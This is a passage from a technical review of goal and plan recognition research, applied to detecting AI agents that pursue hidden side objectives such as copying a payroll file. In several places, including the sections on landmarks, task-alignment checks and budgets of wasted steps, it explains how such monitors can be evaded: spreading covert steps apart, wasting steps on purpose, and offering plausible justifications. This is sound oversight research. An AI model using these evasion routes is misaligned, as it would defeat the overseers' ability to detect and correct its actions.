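The drawback is that the method doesn't treat the absence of payroll steps as evidence against a side objective. If an agent takes only the ten report steps, D is 0 for both the report and the combination, because the method allows for payroll steps that the observer missed or that are still to come. Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 paper describes a partial remedy, which is to delete an action from the planning domain if it is missing from the observations and the observer would certainly have seen it. With a complete log of a finished run, deleting the payroll-copying action makes the combined goal unreachable and clears the agent. This wouldn't work halfway through a run, because the agent might still copy the payroll.

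The method also errs by considering only one optimal plan of each kind. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge that if a goal has four optimal plans and only one fits the observations, the method gives a likelihood of one half instead of one quarter. Interleaving makes this error larger. With the report steps in a fixed order, there are 36 optimal ways to fit in the two payroll steps after the set-up, and the agent used one of them. Counting all 36 would reduce the likelihood for the two goals together from 0.5 to about 0.03. If longer plans are ignored, the ratio for b = 3 then falls from about 200 to about 11. *Plan Recognition as Planning Revisited* (2016) partly addresses this problem by generating many plans and adding up the probabilities of those that reach each goal. In its experiments, this improved recognition in most domains when the observations were unreliable.

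### Counting landmarks

A test based on landmarks takes less computation and doesn't depend on b. A landmark is a fact or action that every plan for a goal must include. To put block A on block B, for example, an agent must at some point be holding A while nothing is on top of B. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* estimates an agent's progress towards each goal as the fraction of that goal's extracted landmarks it has achieved. The recogniser extracts the landmarks once and doesn't need to run a planner repeatedly.

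Suppose there is only one way to produce the sales report and only one way to copy the payroll file, so all ten steps of the report and all five steps of the copy are landmarks. After the three set-up steps, the agent has achieved 3 of 10 landmarks for the report and 3 of 5 for the payroll copy. A recogniser that picks the goal with the highest ratio would flag an honest agent as copying the payroll file, because that goal has fewer steps.

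To reduce this problem, the same work proposes giving more weight to landmarks that few other goals share. A simple version divides each landmark's weight by the number of candidate goals that have it. With these two candidates, the shared steps count for half and the others count fully, which gives these scores:

| Point in the run | Report, plain count | Payroll, plain count | Report, weighted | Payroll, weighted |
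|---|---|---|---|---|
| After step 3 | 30% | 60% | 18% | 43% |
| After step 5 | 40% | 80% | 29% | 71% |
| End of the office trace | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End of an honest run | 100% | 60% | 100% | 43% |

If the agent pursued both goals, both scores reach 100% by the end, because achieving one goal's landmarks doesn't lower the other goal's score. This makes landmark counting attractive for interleaved goals, as long as the recogniser reports every high score instead of only the highest. The early scores are much less useful, because even an honest agent passes through the state in which the payroll copy looks further along than the report.

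The method has trouble with goals that an agent can reach in several ways. If the agent could also export the sales figures from a dashboard, reading the three files would no longer be a landmark. An AI agent with a command line can copy a file in dozens of ways, so specific commands would rarely be landmarks. Facts such as "the payroll data is in the shared folder" would work better, but the recogniser would need logs that record the system's state as well as the commands. Some landmarks also become true only when the harm has already happened.

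### How hard is the calculation?

*Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues, 2024) proves that computing the exact cost differences is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, and no known algorithm solves all of them in polynomial time. Finding the cost of the cheapest plan is already PSPACE-complete, so recognition is at least that hard. It is also no harder, because requiring a plan to include the observations produces another ordinary planning problem.

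This applies to the worst case, and many real problems are much easier. Still, exact recognition was slow in Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 experiments, which needed two planner runs for every candidate goal. They compared an optimal planner with a greedy one that stops at the first plan it finds. Each row below averages 15 problems in which the recogniser was given the agent's whole plan. The percentages show how often the true goal was among those rated most likely.

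| Test | Candidate goals | Optimal planner | Greedy planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling words with blocks | 20 | 2,100 s, 100% | 53 s, 73% |
| Network intrusion | 15 | 179 s, 100% | 6 s, 100% |
| Delivering packages | 10 | 525 s, 100% | 8 s, 100% |
| Preparing a meal | 3 | 488 s, 100% | 0.8 s, 100% |

The intrusion test is the closest to detecting a side objective because its candidate goals included combinations of attacks. It had 180 possible actions, and both planners identified the right combination in every problem when given the whole plan. But it was easier than monitoring an agent because the simulated hacker followed optimal plans and did no legitimate work that could hide the attacks.

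Exact costs take a lot of computation, so most later methods estimate them. Meneguzzi and colleagues use linear programming, a technique for minimising a total subject to constraints. They calculate how many times each action has to occur and ignore the order, which gives a cost that is never higher than the true one. They can also allow for some fraction of the observations being wrong. In one of their examples, an agent with two possible goals produces eight observations, the last of which is noise. Without the observations, each goal costs 3. Including all eight raises the cost to 13 for the right goal and 11 for the wrong one, which favours the wrong goal. If the program may ignore one observation, the costs are 7 and 9, which favours the right goal.

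A monitor should keep this allowance close to zero, because a software log rarely contains actions that didn't happen. With the 20% allowance used in the example, the program could ignore steps 5 and 11 of the office trace, and D for the report alone would fall from 2 to 0. b is a better way to handle the agent's own wasted steps.

### Several goals at once

The cost method can treat a combination of goals as a single hypothesis, but n possible goals give 2ⁿ combinations, counting the empty one. Ten goals give 1,024 combinations and therefore about 2,000 planner runs, which would take around 45 minutes at the speed of the greedy planner in the blocks test. Twenty goals would take about a month. *Domain Independent Goal Recognition* notes that Ramírez and Geffner assume a small, explicitly supplied set of goals. That assumption matters partly because the number of combinations grows so quickly.

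The simplest remedy is to limit how many goals an agent can have at once. If it can have at most three of twenty possible goals, there are 1,350 combinations to consider. The intrusion test had a similar limit. Such a limit seems reasonable for a covert objective, since each additional goal adds steps that someone might notice.

In *Multiple-goal recognition based on planning*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2011) presented what they describe as the first planning-based formulation of the multiple-goal problem. Their method works on two levels and uses the LAMA planner, which Ramírez and Geffner ran in greedy mode, to recognise goals whose steps are spread across different parts of a sequence or pursued in parallel. Chen and colleagues published a fuller version in 2013 and reported that the method was flexible and scaled well over several domains.

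#### Letting the planner choose the combination

*Plan and Goal Recognition as HTN Planning*, by Höller, Behnke and colleagues, uses a single planner run instead of a separate run for each hypothesis. The hierarchical task network (HTN) model contains abstract tasks, such as "make pasta", and rules for breaking them down into smaller tasks until only executable actions remain. A goal is a set of top-level tasks. If the model doesn't specify an order for two of these tasks, the planner can interleave their steps.

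Recognition works as follows:

1. Höller and colleagues add a new task at the very top, which the planner can break down into any of the candidate sets of goals.
2. They modify the actions so that every valid plan has to begin with the observed ones.
3. They run an ordinary HTN planner once. The first choice it makes is the recognised combination of goals, and the rest of its output is the recognised plan, including the steps still to come.

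This partly brings back the library of plans, because someone has to write the rules for breaking down tasks. But the rules are more flexible than fixed recipes, since the planner also tracks preconditions and effects.

Höller and colleagues created a deliberately difficult kitchen test. A cook makes a main dish, possibly with a starter or dessert, and many dishes begin with the same steps. The test has over 1,000 combinations of goals, with an average of 4.27 goals per meal. The steps of one meal can be ordered in more than 2 × 10³⁷ ways. They also used Monroe, an existing collection of disaster-response plans with nearly 2,000 distinct goals. They took 100 plans from each collection and gave the planner progressively longer beginnings of each one, with a limit of ten minutes per problem.

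| | Kitchen | Monroe |
|---|---|---|
| Average plan length | 36.7 actions | 10.7 actions |
| Problems solved within the limit | 99% | 84% |
| Median time | 3.7 s | 43 s |

These times show that recognition can be fast even when the number of possible interleavings is huge. Recognition was less accurate in the kitchen than in Monroe. The planner reported some goals that the cook didn't have, although this false-positive rate fell quickly as it saw more actions. Someone who has seen a cook finish a starter and a main dish still can't know whether a dessert will follow.

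In Monroe, the planner usually identified the type of goal early but often got the details wrong. Much of the error came from one goal, providing heat for a particular person. The plan is to supply electricity and turn on the heating at that person's location, and none of its actions specifies the person. If several people are there, no recogniser can determine whom the heating is for.

Two features of the method would matter for monitoring AI agents. First, every observed action has to fit somewhere in the hierarchy, so the planner can't treat the payroll steps as noise. But, as with Yappr, a single command that the model doesn't cover would leave the planner without any explanation. Second, the planner generates only one plan and tends to find short ones, whereas a monitor needs to estimate how plausible a side objective is even when a simpler explanation exists. Höller and colleagues name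 probabilities over the candidates as the natural next step.

#### Scoring each goal separately

In *Multi-Agent Intention Recognition and Progression*, Dann, Yao and colleagues score one goal at a time instead of scoring combinations of goals. They build on a method that trains a policy for each goal using reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). The policy π_g(a | s) is the probability that an agent pursuing goal g takes action a in state s. Training a policy for every combination of n goals would require 2ⁿ policies, so they train only n.

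The score for a goal measures how surprising the agent's actions would be if it were pursuing that goal alone. Each action contributes −ln π_g(a | s), which is about 0.7 if the goal's policy gives the action a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the probability is one in 100. The score is a moving average that gives more weight to recent actions. Dann and colleagues infer that the agent is pursuing every goal whose score is within a threshold δ = 2.5 of the lowest score.

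This takes less than a millisecond per decision, but the threshold can't distinguish an agent that might have either of two goals from one that has both. A report policy and a payroll policy would fit the office agent's set-up steps about equally well, so the recogniser would attribute both goals to every honest agent. Dann and colleagues can tolerate such mistakes because they want to predict an agent's next few actions, but an overseer investigating a payroll theft could not.

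They also acknowledge the opposite error, in which the recogniser initially misses a goal that the agent will pursue later. This happens in one of their examples from Craft World, a grid where agents collect materials and make objects. The observed agent's goals are to make an axe, a bed and a bridge. It first picks up iron, which is useful for axes and bridges but not for beds, so the recogniser's score for the bed becomes very low. The score recovers only when the agent moves on to collect wood. If an agent spent most of its time on the assigned task, the recogniser would miss a side objective in this way for much longer.

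Dann and colleagues tested their agent in ten Craft World scenarios in which the players were indifferent to each other, allied or opposed. In each scenario, they paired it with four kinds of partner and ran 500 random games per pairing. They compared it with a scheduler that ignored the other player and with one that was told the other player's goals. Their agent beat the first in all 40 pairings, by 0.79 points on average, and scored only 0.20 points less than the second. These scores show that the inferred goals were useful, but they do not measure how often the goals were correct. The observed agents made no attempt to hide their goals, even in the opposed scenarios.

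Two scenarios tested what happens when a true goal is missing from the recogniser's list of possible goals. In one, the other player wanted a plank and a stick, but the list contained only cloth and planks. The agent still did well. In the other, the player wanted only a stick, and the agent did worse than the scheduler given the true goal but better than the one that ignored the other player. Dann and colleagues suggest that the plank acted as a substitute for the stick, because making either requires wood. Similarly, a monitor whose list contained something close to the true objective might flag the right steps under the wrong name, such as labelling a payroll theft as an unauthorised backup.

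For AI agents, a language model could perhaps supply the action probabilities without special training, by estimating how likely an agent with a given goal would be to issue each command. This extrapolates from Craft World, where an agent has only six possible actions. The commands would again need to be sorted into types first.

### Benchmarks and the planners that made them

The results above come mostly from agents that are planners, and the recogniser may use similar planning techniques. Participants in the workshop *GAPRec 2011* (2011) debated how to recognise plans without bias when a heuristic (a rule of thumb that guides a planner's search) generated them. As a precaution, Höller and colleagues created their kitchen plans with a different type of planner from the one they used for recognition.

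Abdelwahed and colleagues argue that this bias affects all existing goal recognition datasets. The standard datasets also treat each observed sequence as a separate problem, although an agent can usually reach the same goal in several ways. A recogniser can therefore score well by handling the kind of plan that a particular planner tends to produce.

They used a planner that finds many different plans to generate five for each goal, then measured the share of these plans for which a recogniser identified the right goal. They call this share the version coverage score. In their opening example, with blocks and four candidate goals, they hid half the actions in each of the five plans. The landmark recogniser identified the right goal for only one of the five plans.

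Their main test applied the same recogniser to the full set of standard problems. One measure was the share of its selected goals that were correct. When they required success on all five versions, this fell from 95% to 93% with every action visible, and from 91% to 54% with half the actions hidden. The figures show that success on one plan for a goal is a poor guide to success on others when the trace has gaps. They don't isolate the effect of planner bias, because some decline is inevitable when the recogniser must get five versions right instead of one.

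The study also reports accuracy, which stays above 75% throughout, but that measure is too generous because it counts every wrong goal the recogniser leaves out as a correct answer. With 20 candidates, a recogniser that always selects one wrong goal and misses the one true goal makes only two mistakes, so it scores 90%.

The bias is probably worse when moving from planners to language-model agents. The five plans in the new dataset still come from a planner and contain no retries or abandoned attempts. A fairer test for monitoring would use many runs of the same assigned task from several agents, with and without a side objective, and check whether a recogniser gives consistent answers across agents.

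## What changes when the monitor already knows the assigned task?

The recognisers described so far start with a list of goals and have to work out which ones the agent is pursuing. The overseer of an AI agent already knows the assigned task. For the office agent, that task is the sales report, so every plausible hypothesis includes it, and the overseer has to determine whether it explains the whole trace.

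A monitor that knows the assigned task has fewer combinations of goals to consider. Of the 1,350 combinations of up to three goals out of twenty, only 191 include the assigned report. The annual audit explained all twelve steps of the office trace, but nobody assigned an audit, so an agent carrying one out would also be pursuing a side objective.

Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka distinguish two ways of using a plan library against an adversary. An anomaly recogniser has a library of normal plans and raises an alarm if none of them explains the trace. A suspicion recogniser has a library that includes harmful plans and looks for evidence of those. The choice depends partly on whether the overseer can describe the harmful behaviour in advance. People can describe what a fight looks like, so a camera system can look for fights directly. But there are very few recorded attacks on airport terminals,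 and nobody can list all the ways one might begin. AI agents probably present both cases, since payroll theft is easy to describe but many other side objectives are not.

### Flagging steps that the task doesn't explain

An anomaly check needs a definition of when a task explains a step. Lesh and Etzioni provide one in their goal recogniser for Unix commands. One action supports a later one if it makes true something the later action requires, and nothing in between undoes it. A plan contains no irrelevant actions if every action supports another action or the goal.

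In the office trace, a monitor can work backwards from the saved report. Saving the report requires a written report and a connection to the shared folder, writing it requires the totals, and so on back to the log-in. This accounts for every step except 5 and 11, two of the twelve. Step 5, reading the payroll file, supports writing the copy in step 11, but nothing the report needs depends on the copy.

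Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka's anomaly recogniser matches each observation to steps in its plan library, then discards the plans that don't fit the order of events so far. If none are left, it raises an alarm. It is fast because it doesn't calculate probabilities.

The recogniser was tested on people's walking paths. It divided the floor into 55 cm squares and stored the sequences of squares that normal walkers crossed. Neighbouring squares overlapped, and a larger overlap made the recogniser more tolerant of small deviations. The test used 100 noisy copies of a normal path from a surveillance video and 100 copies of a path that curved away from it towards the end. With an overlap of 11 to 15 cm, the recogniser flagged every abnormal path and no normal ones.

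These perfect scores don't account for timing. With an overlap of up to about 12 cm, the alarm typically came before the person had left the normal path, so the recogniser flagged the right walkers but based on normal movement. Timing was best at an overlap of 16 cm, with 1% of alarms too early and 1% too late. A monitor for AI agents could likewise flag a bad run because of a harmless step, and a score that counts only whole runs would not reveal the mistake.

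The recogniser also did well on real data from a commercial tracking system, wrongly flagging four of 164 normal paths (2.4%). It caught a person who made a U-turn and another who stood still for too long, but one example of each is too few to reliably estimate how many abnormal paths it would miss.

For an AI agent, the overlap corresponds to how coarsely the monitor groups commands. If the monitor treats "read a file in the finance directory" as a single type of action, it can't distinguish reading the payroll file from reading another sales file. If it treats every file name as a separate type, an honest agent that opens a corrected version of the January figures will trigger an alarm.

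No setting helps if every step of the side objective also supports the assigned task. Suppose the company really does assign the audit, which requires the agent to save a copy of the payroll file to the shared folder. If the agent also wants the copy there so that an outsider can take it, the monitor will find no unexplained step.

### Looking for goals the overseer fears

A suspicion check measures progress towards a list of harmful goals, so it would still apply when the monitor is given the assigned task, and that information makes the measurement more useful. The plain landmark count put an honest agent 60% of the way to a payroll copy after the set-up steps. A monitor given the task can exclude those shared steps and count only reading the payroll file and writing the copy. An honest run then scores 0 out of 2 throughout, while the office trace scores 1 after step 5 and 2 after step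 11.

Harmful goals are usually rare, so a recogniser that picks the most probable explanation will tend to pick a harmless one. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka (2007), in *Incorporating Observer Biases in Keyhole Plan Recognition (Efficiently!)*, propose ranking explanations by their expected cost to the observer instead:

expected cost = probability of the explanation × cost to the observer if it is true.

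In Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka's main example, a passenger in an airport stops and bends down, but the observer can't see whether she is carrying anything. The probability is 0.4 that she is putting down a bag and 0.6 that she is picking something up. They set the cost of a bag on the floor at 10 and the cost of picking something up at 0. The expected costs are therefore 4 and 0, so the recogniser focuses on the possibility that she is putting down a bag, even though it is less probable.

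The same calculation applies to the office trace, using the probabilities from the pending-set model. Suppose a payroll copy would cost the company 1,000 and an idle look at the file would cost 1. After step 5, the copy is 20% likely, so its expected cost is 200, compared with 0.8 for the look. By step 10, the copy's probability has fallen to 1%, but its expected cost is still 10, compared with about 1 for the look. The copy therefore still ranks first while the agent waits.

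The monitor also needs an alarm threshold, which makes the harm values difficult to set. With a threshold of 50, the monitor raises an alarm at step 5. But if someone sets the harm of a payroll copy at 10,000, the expected harm is already about 70 at step 4, before the agent has touched the payroll file, so every honest run would trigger an alarm. An earlier air-combat program had an extreme version of this problem because it always assumed the most harmful explanation, such as a missile launch, however unlikely. Multiplying harm by probability avoids this only if the harm values are in reasonable proportion to each other.

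Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka also tested adding up costs over time. They simulated 100 drivers who zigzagged between two lanes and 100 who drove straight, and observed each driver 20 times. Each observation had a 10% chance of reporting the wrong lane. A single lane change is normal, so the recogniser added up the expected cost of the most costly explanation at each observation. With a threshold of 50, it flagged all the zigzagging drivers and 1% of the safe ones. They chose this threshold after seeing the results for these 200 drivers, so the error rate on new drivers could be higher.

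Adding up costs would suit a side objective whose steps are individually harmless. *Detection of suspicious behavior from a sparse set of multiagent interactions* extends the method to cases where no single event is enough to mark someone as suspicious. In one extension, the cost rises faster with each repetition, for example when someone turns away every time a police officer passes.

The weakness of a suspicion check is its list. If the office agent deletes the company's backups and nobody thought to include that goal, its score for a payroll copy stays at zero. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka therefore combine the two checks. Their system first looks for any explanation in its library and reports an anomaly if there is none. Otherwise, it calculates the expected costs of the remaining explanations and reports suspicious behaviour if the highest one passes a threshold. For the office agent,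 the two checks would give these results:

| Run | Anomaly check against the assigned task | Suspicion check for a payroll copy |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | No alarm | No alarm |
| Report with a payroll copy | Flags steps 5 and 11 | Alarm |
| Report with the backups deleted | Flags the deletion | No alarm |
| Assigned audit, with the payroll copy meant for an outsider | No alarm | Alarm, as in every honest audit |
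| Honest report, with the payroll file opened by mistake | Flags the file | Halfway to an alarm |

The combination covers the deleted backups, but it doesn't solve the audit case, where the suspicion check can't distinguish a dishonest agent from an honest one. It also relies on the agent not adapting to the monitor. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka point out that if an adversary knows about the observer, innocent behaviour may be an act, which makes it hard to rule out any explanation.

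### Honest agents that wander

The last row of the table is probably the most common problem. Honest agents explore, retry, check their work and make mistakes, all of which add steps that aren't strictly necessary for the task.

Lesh and Etzioni assume that people don't enter irrelevant commands. They argue that without such an assumption an observer could infer nothing from the trace, because any action might be unrelated to the goal. Their recogniser allows for inefficiency, such as finding out how much memory a directory uses by listing the files and adding up their sizes instead of using the command that gives the total. But if the person then searches a file for the word "motivating", the recogniser rejects the memory goal, because the search can't contribute to it. A monitor that applied the same rule to an AI agent would reject the assigned task after one irrelevant command. With 249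 types of goal, the recogniser took about 1.4 seconds to process each command on a 1990s workstation.

The definition of support could still help a monitor interpret steps that the assigned task doesn't explain. In the office trace, step 5 supports step 11, so the unexplained steps form a small plan, whereas opening a file by mistake supports no other step. A monitor could give more weight to unexplained steps that support one another. However, step 5 looks like an isolated mistake until the agent makes the copy. Honest agents also leave behind steps that support one another when they abandon a plan, for example when they install a program and run it, then find that it doesn't work.

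#### Confidence when behaviour fits no goal

Cost-based recognisers allow for wasted steps, but Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, found that the standard likelihood formula handles such steps badly. They call behaviour irrational if it is inefficient for every goal on the list. Suppose a cook's possible goals are fried eggs, boiled potatoes and chicken soup. Peeling potatoes is not irrational, because it makes sense for one of these goals, but heating the oven is, because it doesn't help with any of them.

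A recogniser should become less certain as an agent's behaviour becomes more irrational, but Masters and Sardina proved that the formula can make it more certain. If an agent wastes the same number of steps with respect to every goal, the leading goal becomes more probable. The cause is the 1 in the denominator of the likelihood, 1/(1 + e^(bD)), where D is the extra cost. When D is small, the 1 reduces the differences between the goals' probabilities, but as D grows for every goal, the 1 matters less and the differences increase.

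Their replacement drops the 1 and makes b depend on how efficient the agent has been. For each goal, they divide the cost of the cheapest plan by the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions. The highest of these ratios is the agent's rationality score, and b is that score raised to a chosen power. In one example, an agent on a grid heads straight for one of three goals, then starts walking in circles and keeps returning to the same cell. The two formulas give the leading goal these probabilities:

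| Visit to the cell | Standard formula, b = 0.1 | Masters and Sardina's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 42% | 98% |
| 2nd | 47% | 58% |
| 3rd | 48% | 43% |
| 10th | 48% | 34% |

After ten visits, their formula gives the three goals almost equal probabilities. The later journal version, *Expecting the unexpected*, adds that the standard formula's errors may be noticeable only when the agent is highly irrational.

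The rationality score could also measure how badly a trace fits the assigned task. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka note that there is no generally accepted way to do this for anomalies. If the report is the only goal on the list, the office trace scores 10/12 ≈ 0.83, the same as an honest agent that opens two irrelevant files. Adding the combined goal to the list separates the two cases, as it did with the cost differences. The office trace then scores 12/12 = 1, and the honest run scores 12/14 ≈ 0.86.

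The difference almost disappears in long, messy runs. An honest agent that takes 30 steps to do the ten-step report scores 0.33 against the report alone, and adding the two payroll steps lowers this only to 0.31. Masters and Sardina suggest that a very low score could be a reason for extra surveillance. For AI agents, this test would probably flag many honest runs. An agent with a side objective could also deliberately waste steps to make the recogniser less certain about everything.

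#### Students with a set exercise

Educational software provides real logs of people straying as they work on a known task. *Plan Recognition in Exploratory Domains* (Gal, Reddy and colleagues, 2012) studied TinkerPlots, a program that teaches statistics to schoolchildren. In one exercise, the chance of rain is 75% each day, and students must find the probability of rain on four days in a row. They can build one spinner and use it four times, or build four and use each once. Students also switch between activities, make mistakes and take steps that don't help solve the problem.

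The recogniser knows which exercise the student is doing and has experts' recipes for solving it. It looks for a set of actions that makes up a complete solution and separates it from the rest. Gal and colleagues proved that finding such a set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Their exhaustive methods found the plan whenever the recipes covered the student's solution. Methods that use rules of thumb took about a tenth of the time. They did 25% worse than the exhaustive methods on adults' logs, but only 4% worse on logs from schoolchildren, the program's intended users.

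This is encouraging for the first half of a monitor's job, finding the assigned task in a messy trace. The second half is interpreting the remaining actions. A teacher using these recognisers doesn't need to do that and can treat those actions as extraneous or mistaken, but an overseer would need to look for a second plan among them.

Some of the rules of thumb might also make a side objective harder to detect. Uzan, Dekel and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Recognition for Exploratory Learning Environments Using Interleaved Temporal Search*, tested a recogniser on 68 logs from TinkerPlots and a virtual chemistry laboratory. It tries to combine nearby actions first, on the assumption that actions close together in time are more likely to serve the same subgoal. Judged against an expert's reading of the logs, it matched or outperformed recognisers designed for each program separately. The assumption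 makes sense for students, but an agent could spread out the steps of a side objective. Even in the short office trace, the two payroll steps are six steps apart.

#### Learning what unexplained steps mean

A step can be evidence of a goal even if it doesn't help achieve that goal. *Goal Recognition via Model-based and Model-free Techniques* (Borrajo, Gopalakrishnan and Potluru, 2020) uses a simple banking test to show this. Simulated customers earn money and then either buy a house or pay for college. Customers who want a house always open a savings account first, though neither goal requires one. A planner's model of the domain therefore gives a recogniser no reason to connect the account with the house.

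Borrajo and colleagues trained two learning systems on example traces. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, identified the right goal every time after seeing 10% of the trace. A neural network that reads the actions in order was right 80% of the time, the same as always guessing the more common goal. The planning-based recogniser in the study couldn't run on this test because it doesn't handle quantities such as bank balances, so its inability to use the clue was argued but not tested. The clue was also perfectly reliable, unlike most real habits.

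The most practical use of learning for an overseer may be to identify which unnecessary steps are normal. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) trains a separate model of behaviour for each goal from recordings of agents pursuing it, sometimes inefficiently. In one example, a person always walks to the grocery store through a park. If this person sets off in another direction, the store becomes a less likely destination, even if the new route is just as short.

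In one test of GRAIL, agents on a grid made pointless turns before every move. With six possible goals and 30% of the trace visible, the best version of GRAIL scored 0.84 on F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. A standard recogniser that had learned efficient behaviour scored 0.57. With only two goals and 10% of the trace visible, the standard recogniser did slightly better than GRAIL, at 0.83 against 0.80.

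A company could apply this idea by training a model on many honest runs of the sales report. A step would then count as unexplained if it is unusual for this agent, rather than if the task doesn't need it. Opening the wrong sales file might be normal, but opening the payroll file would not be. Elhadad and colleagues did not test this, and it depends on the recorded runs being honest. If the agent copied the payroll file in many of them, the model would learn to treat the copying as part of compiling the report.

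### Checking each step against the task

Defences against prompt injection involve the same recognition problem. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or email. For example, the January sales file might contain a line telling the agent to copy the payroll file to the shared folder. If the agent obeys, it is pursuing an objective the company didn't assign.

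One defence is a task-alignment check, which typically works like this:

1. A second language model acts as the monitor and receives the user's original request.
2. Each time the agent proposes a tool call, the monitor reads the call and the relevant earlier steps.
3. It judges whether the call contributes to the request, either directly or by preparing for something else that does.
4. If the call doesn't contribute, the surrounding software blocks it or asks a person to approve it.

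This is an anomaly check in which a language model's judgement replaces the plan library. Nobody has to write recipes or sort commands into types, and the monitor can accept a reasonable detour that no recipe contains. However, the later steps that a call might support haven't happened yet, so the monitor has to predict what the agent will need and can't apply Lesh and Etzioni's definition exactly.

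Good results against prompt injection would probably overstate how well such a check detects an agent's own side objective. An injected instruction appears in the agent's inputs, where a monitor can find it, and is often unrelated to the task. An agent with its own objective leaves no such text and can choose steps that are easy to justify. It might explain that it is reading the payroll file to check the sales staff's commissions, and later that it is saving its source files alongside the report. A monitor that judges each call separately could accept both explanations. If it rejects them, it will also block honest agents that have good reasons for the same actions.

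## When is a side objective unrecognisable even if every action is seen?

A complete and accurate log of the agent's actions can fit two goals equally well. The agent's next few actions sometimes show which goal it has, but in other cases no later action can distinguish them.

### How long a goal can stay ambiguous

*Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) introduced a measure of how long an observer may have to wait to learn an agent's goal. Its example is an airport hall laid out as a grid. Passengers enter in the middle of one side and walk to either the domestic or the international gate on the far side. They can't walk diagonally, so the shortest route to either gate takes six steps, four up and two sideways. A passenger who starts by stepping sideways reveals their gate immediately, but one who goes straight up doesn't reveal it during the first four steps.

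Keren and colleagues call a path non-distinctive if it begins an optimal plan for at least two of the possible goals. The worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) is the length of the longest such path. If Π\*(G) is the set of optimal plans for goal G, then

wcd = max |π|, over all paths π that begin both a plan in Π\*(G′) and a plan in Π\*(G″), for two different goals G′ and G″.

In the airport, the wcd is 4, assuming that passengers take optimal routes, actions have predictable outcomes and the observer sees everything. Under these conditions, once an agent has taken more steps than the wcd, its actions fit at most one goal. The wcd can't exceed the number of steps needed to reach the second most distant goal, because two plans can't share more steps than the shorter one has.

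Keren and colleagues calculate the wcd for two goals by giving an ordinary planner a problem with two imaginary agents, one for each goal. The agents start together and get a small discount for every action they take jointly. The discount is too small to justify a detour (less than 1/6 of a step in the airport), so both agents follow optimal plans but stay together as long as they can. The wcd is the number of joint actions they take before they split.

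A goal is a set of facts, so the measure can also compare an assigned task with and without a side objective, although this is an extrapolation from the published work. The sales report takes 10 steps, and the report plus the payroll copy takes 12. The two payroll steps depend only on the set-up steps, so an agent with both goals can finish the report first, copy the payroll file last, and still take only 12 steps. Its first 10 steps are then a complete optimal plan for the report. The wcd is therefore 10, the highest value possible for these two goals. In general, the wcd equals the length of the assigned task whenever an agent can leave the side objective until the end without lengthening the combined plan.

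A high wcd delays recognition but does not prevent it. At step 11 the agent has to read the payroll file, which no optimal plan for the report includes, so the observer gets one step of warning before the copy. Until then, the observer may still think a side objective unlikely because side objectives are rare, but ten steps of flawless work on the report are no evidence against one. Anschel and Keren (2026) similarly argue in *WoRD* that a recogniser makes a mistake if it commits to one goal while the actions are still ambiguous, even if that goal turns out to be the right one.

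#### Agents that waste steps

An observer can have to wait longer to recognise the goal if agents don't always take the shortest route. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2015) proves that giving agents a larger budget of extra steps never lowers the wcd. In the airport example, a budget of two extra steps raises the wcd from 4 to 6 (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019, *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*), because a passenger can use both steps while crossing the hall and still reach either gate within the limit.

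In the office example, even a small budget is enough to hide the whole side objective:

| Extra steps allowed | wcd | First step that is certain to reveal the side objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Reading the payroll file |
| 1 | 11 | Writing the copy |
| 2 | 12 | None |

With a budget of two, the full 12-step trace counts as an acceptable, slightly wasteful way to write a report. Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo (2024), in *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign*, express the budget as a ratio to the optimal plan instead of a number of steps. The trace passes as an honest report at a ratio of 1.2. The same ratio would allow 20 unexplained steps in a 100-step task, so longer tasks can hide longer side objectives.

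By this standard, most short side objectives would be unrecognisable, because language-model agents often waste far more than 20% of their steps. But this strict standard counts a goal as recognised only if every other goal is impossible. A probabilistic recogniser can also use the fact that the two extra steps are exactly the ones needed to copy the payroll.

### Side objectives that cost nothing

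As with the assigned audit, a side objective may need no steps beyond the task itself. Suppose an agent wants to leave the payroll figures in a shared folder for an outsider, and this month's report, which goes in that folder, has to contain them. Every way of doing the task then also achieves the side objective.

Let G be the facts the task requires and S the facts the side objective requires. If every plan that achieves G also achieves S, then G and G ∪ S have exactly the same plans. The cheapest plan that includes the observed actions costs the same for both, and so does the cheapest plan that doesn't. The cost difference D is therefore equal, and

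P(O | G ∪ S) / P(O | G) = 1.

This holds for any observations O and any assumption about the agent's efficiency. *Goal Identification Control Using an Information Entropy-Based Goal Uncertainty Metric* (Xu and Yin, 2019) applies a version of Bayes' rule to goal recognition, in which each goal's probability is proportional to its prior multiplied by this likelihood. Because the likelihood is the same with or without the side objective, an observer who starts with a 1% suspicion would still be at 1% after reading the entire log. A better planner wouldn't help, and neither would a language model that read the same actions. The observer would need other evidence, such as the agent's written reasoning, which might reveal the motive.

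The run does no more harm than the assigned work would have, since an honest agent would have left the same figures in the same folder. The motive still matters because it may affect what the agent does on another occasion.

Observing the agent on other assignments can also help to reveal a side objective. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's objective from its behaviour, usually as a reward function, which gives a numerical value to each outcome or action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that two reward functions can lead to exactly the same optimal behaviour, in which case observing that behaviour can't distinguish them. They also describe earlier work showing that information from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. If next month's report leaves out the payroll figures, an agent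 with the side objective of getting them into the folder will have to take extra steps, which can reveal an objective that was unrecognisable in this month's assignment.

#### Choosing between equally good outputs

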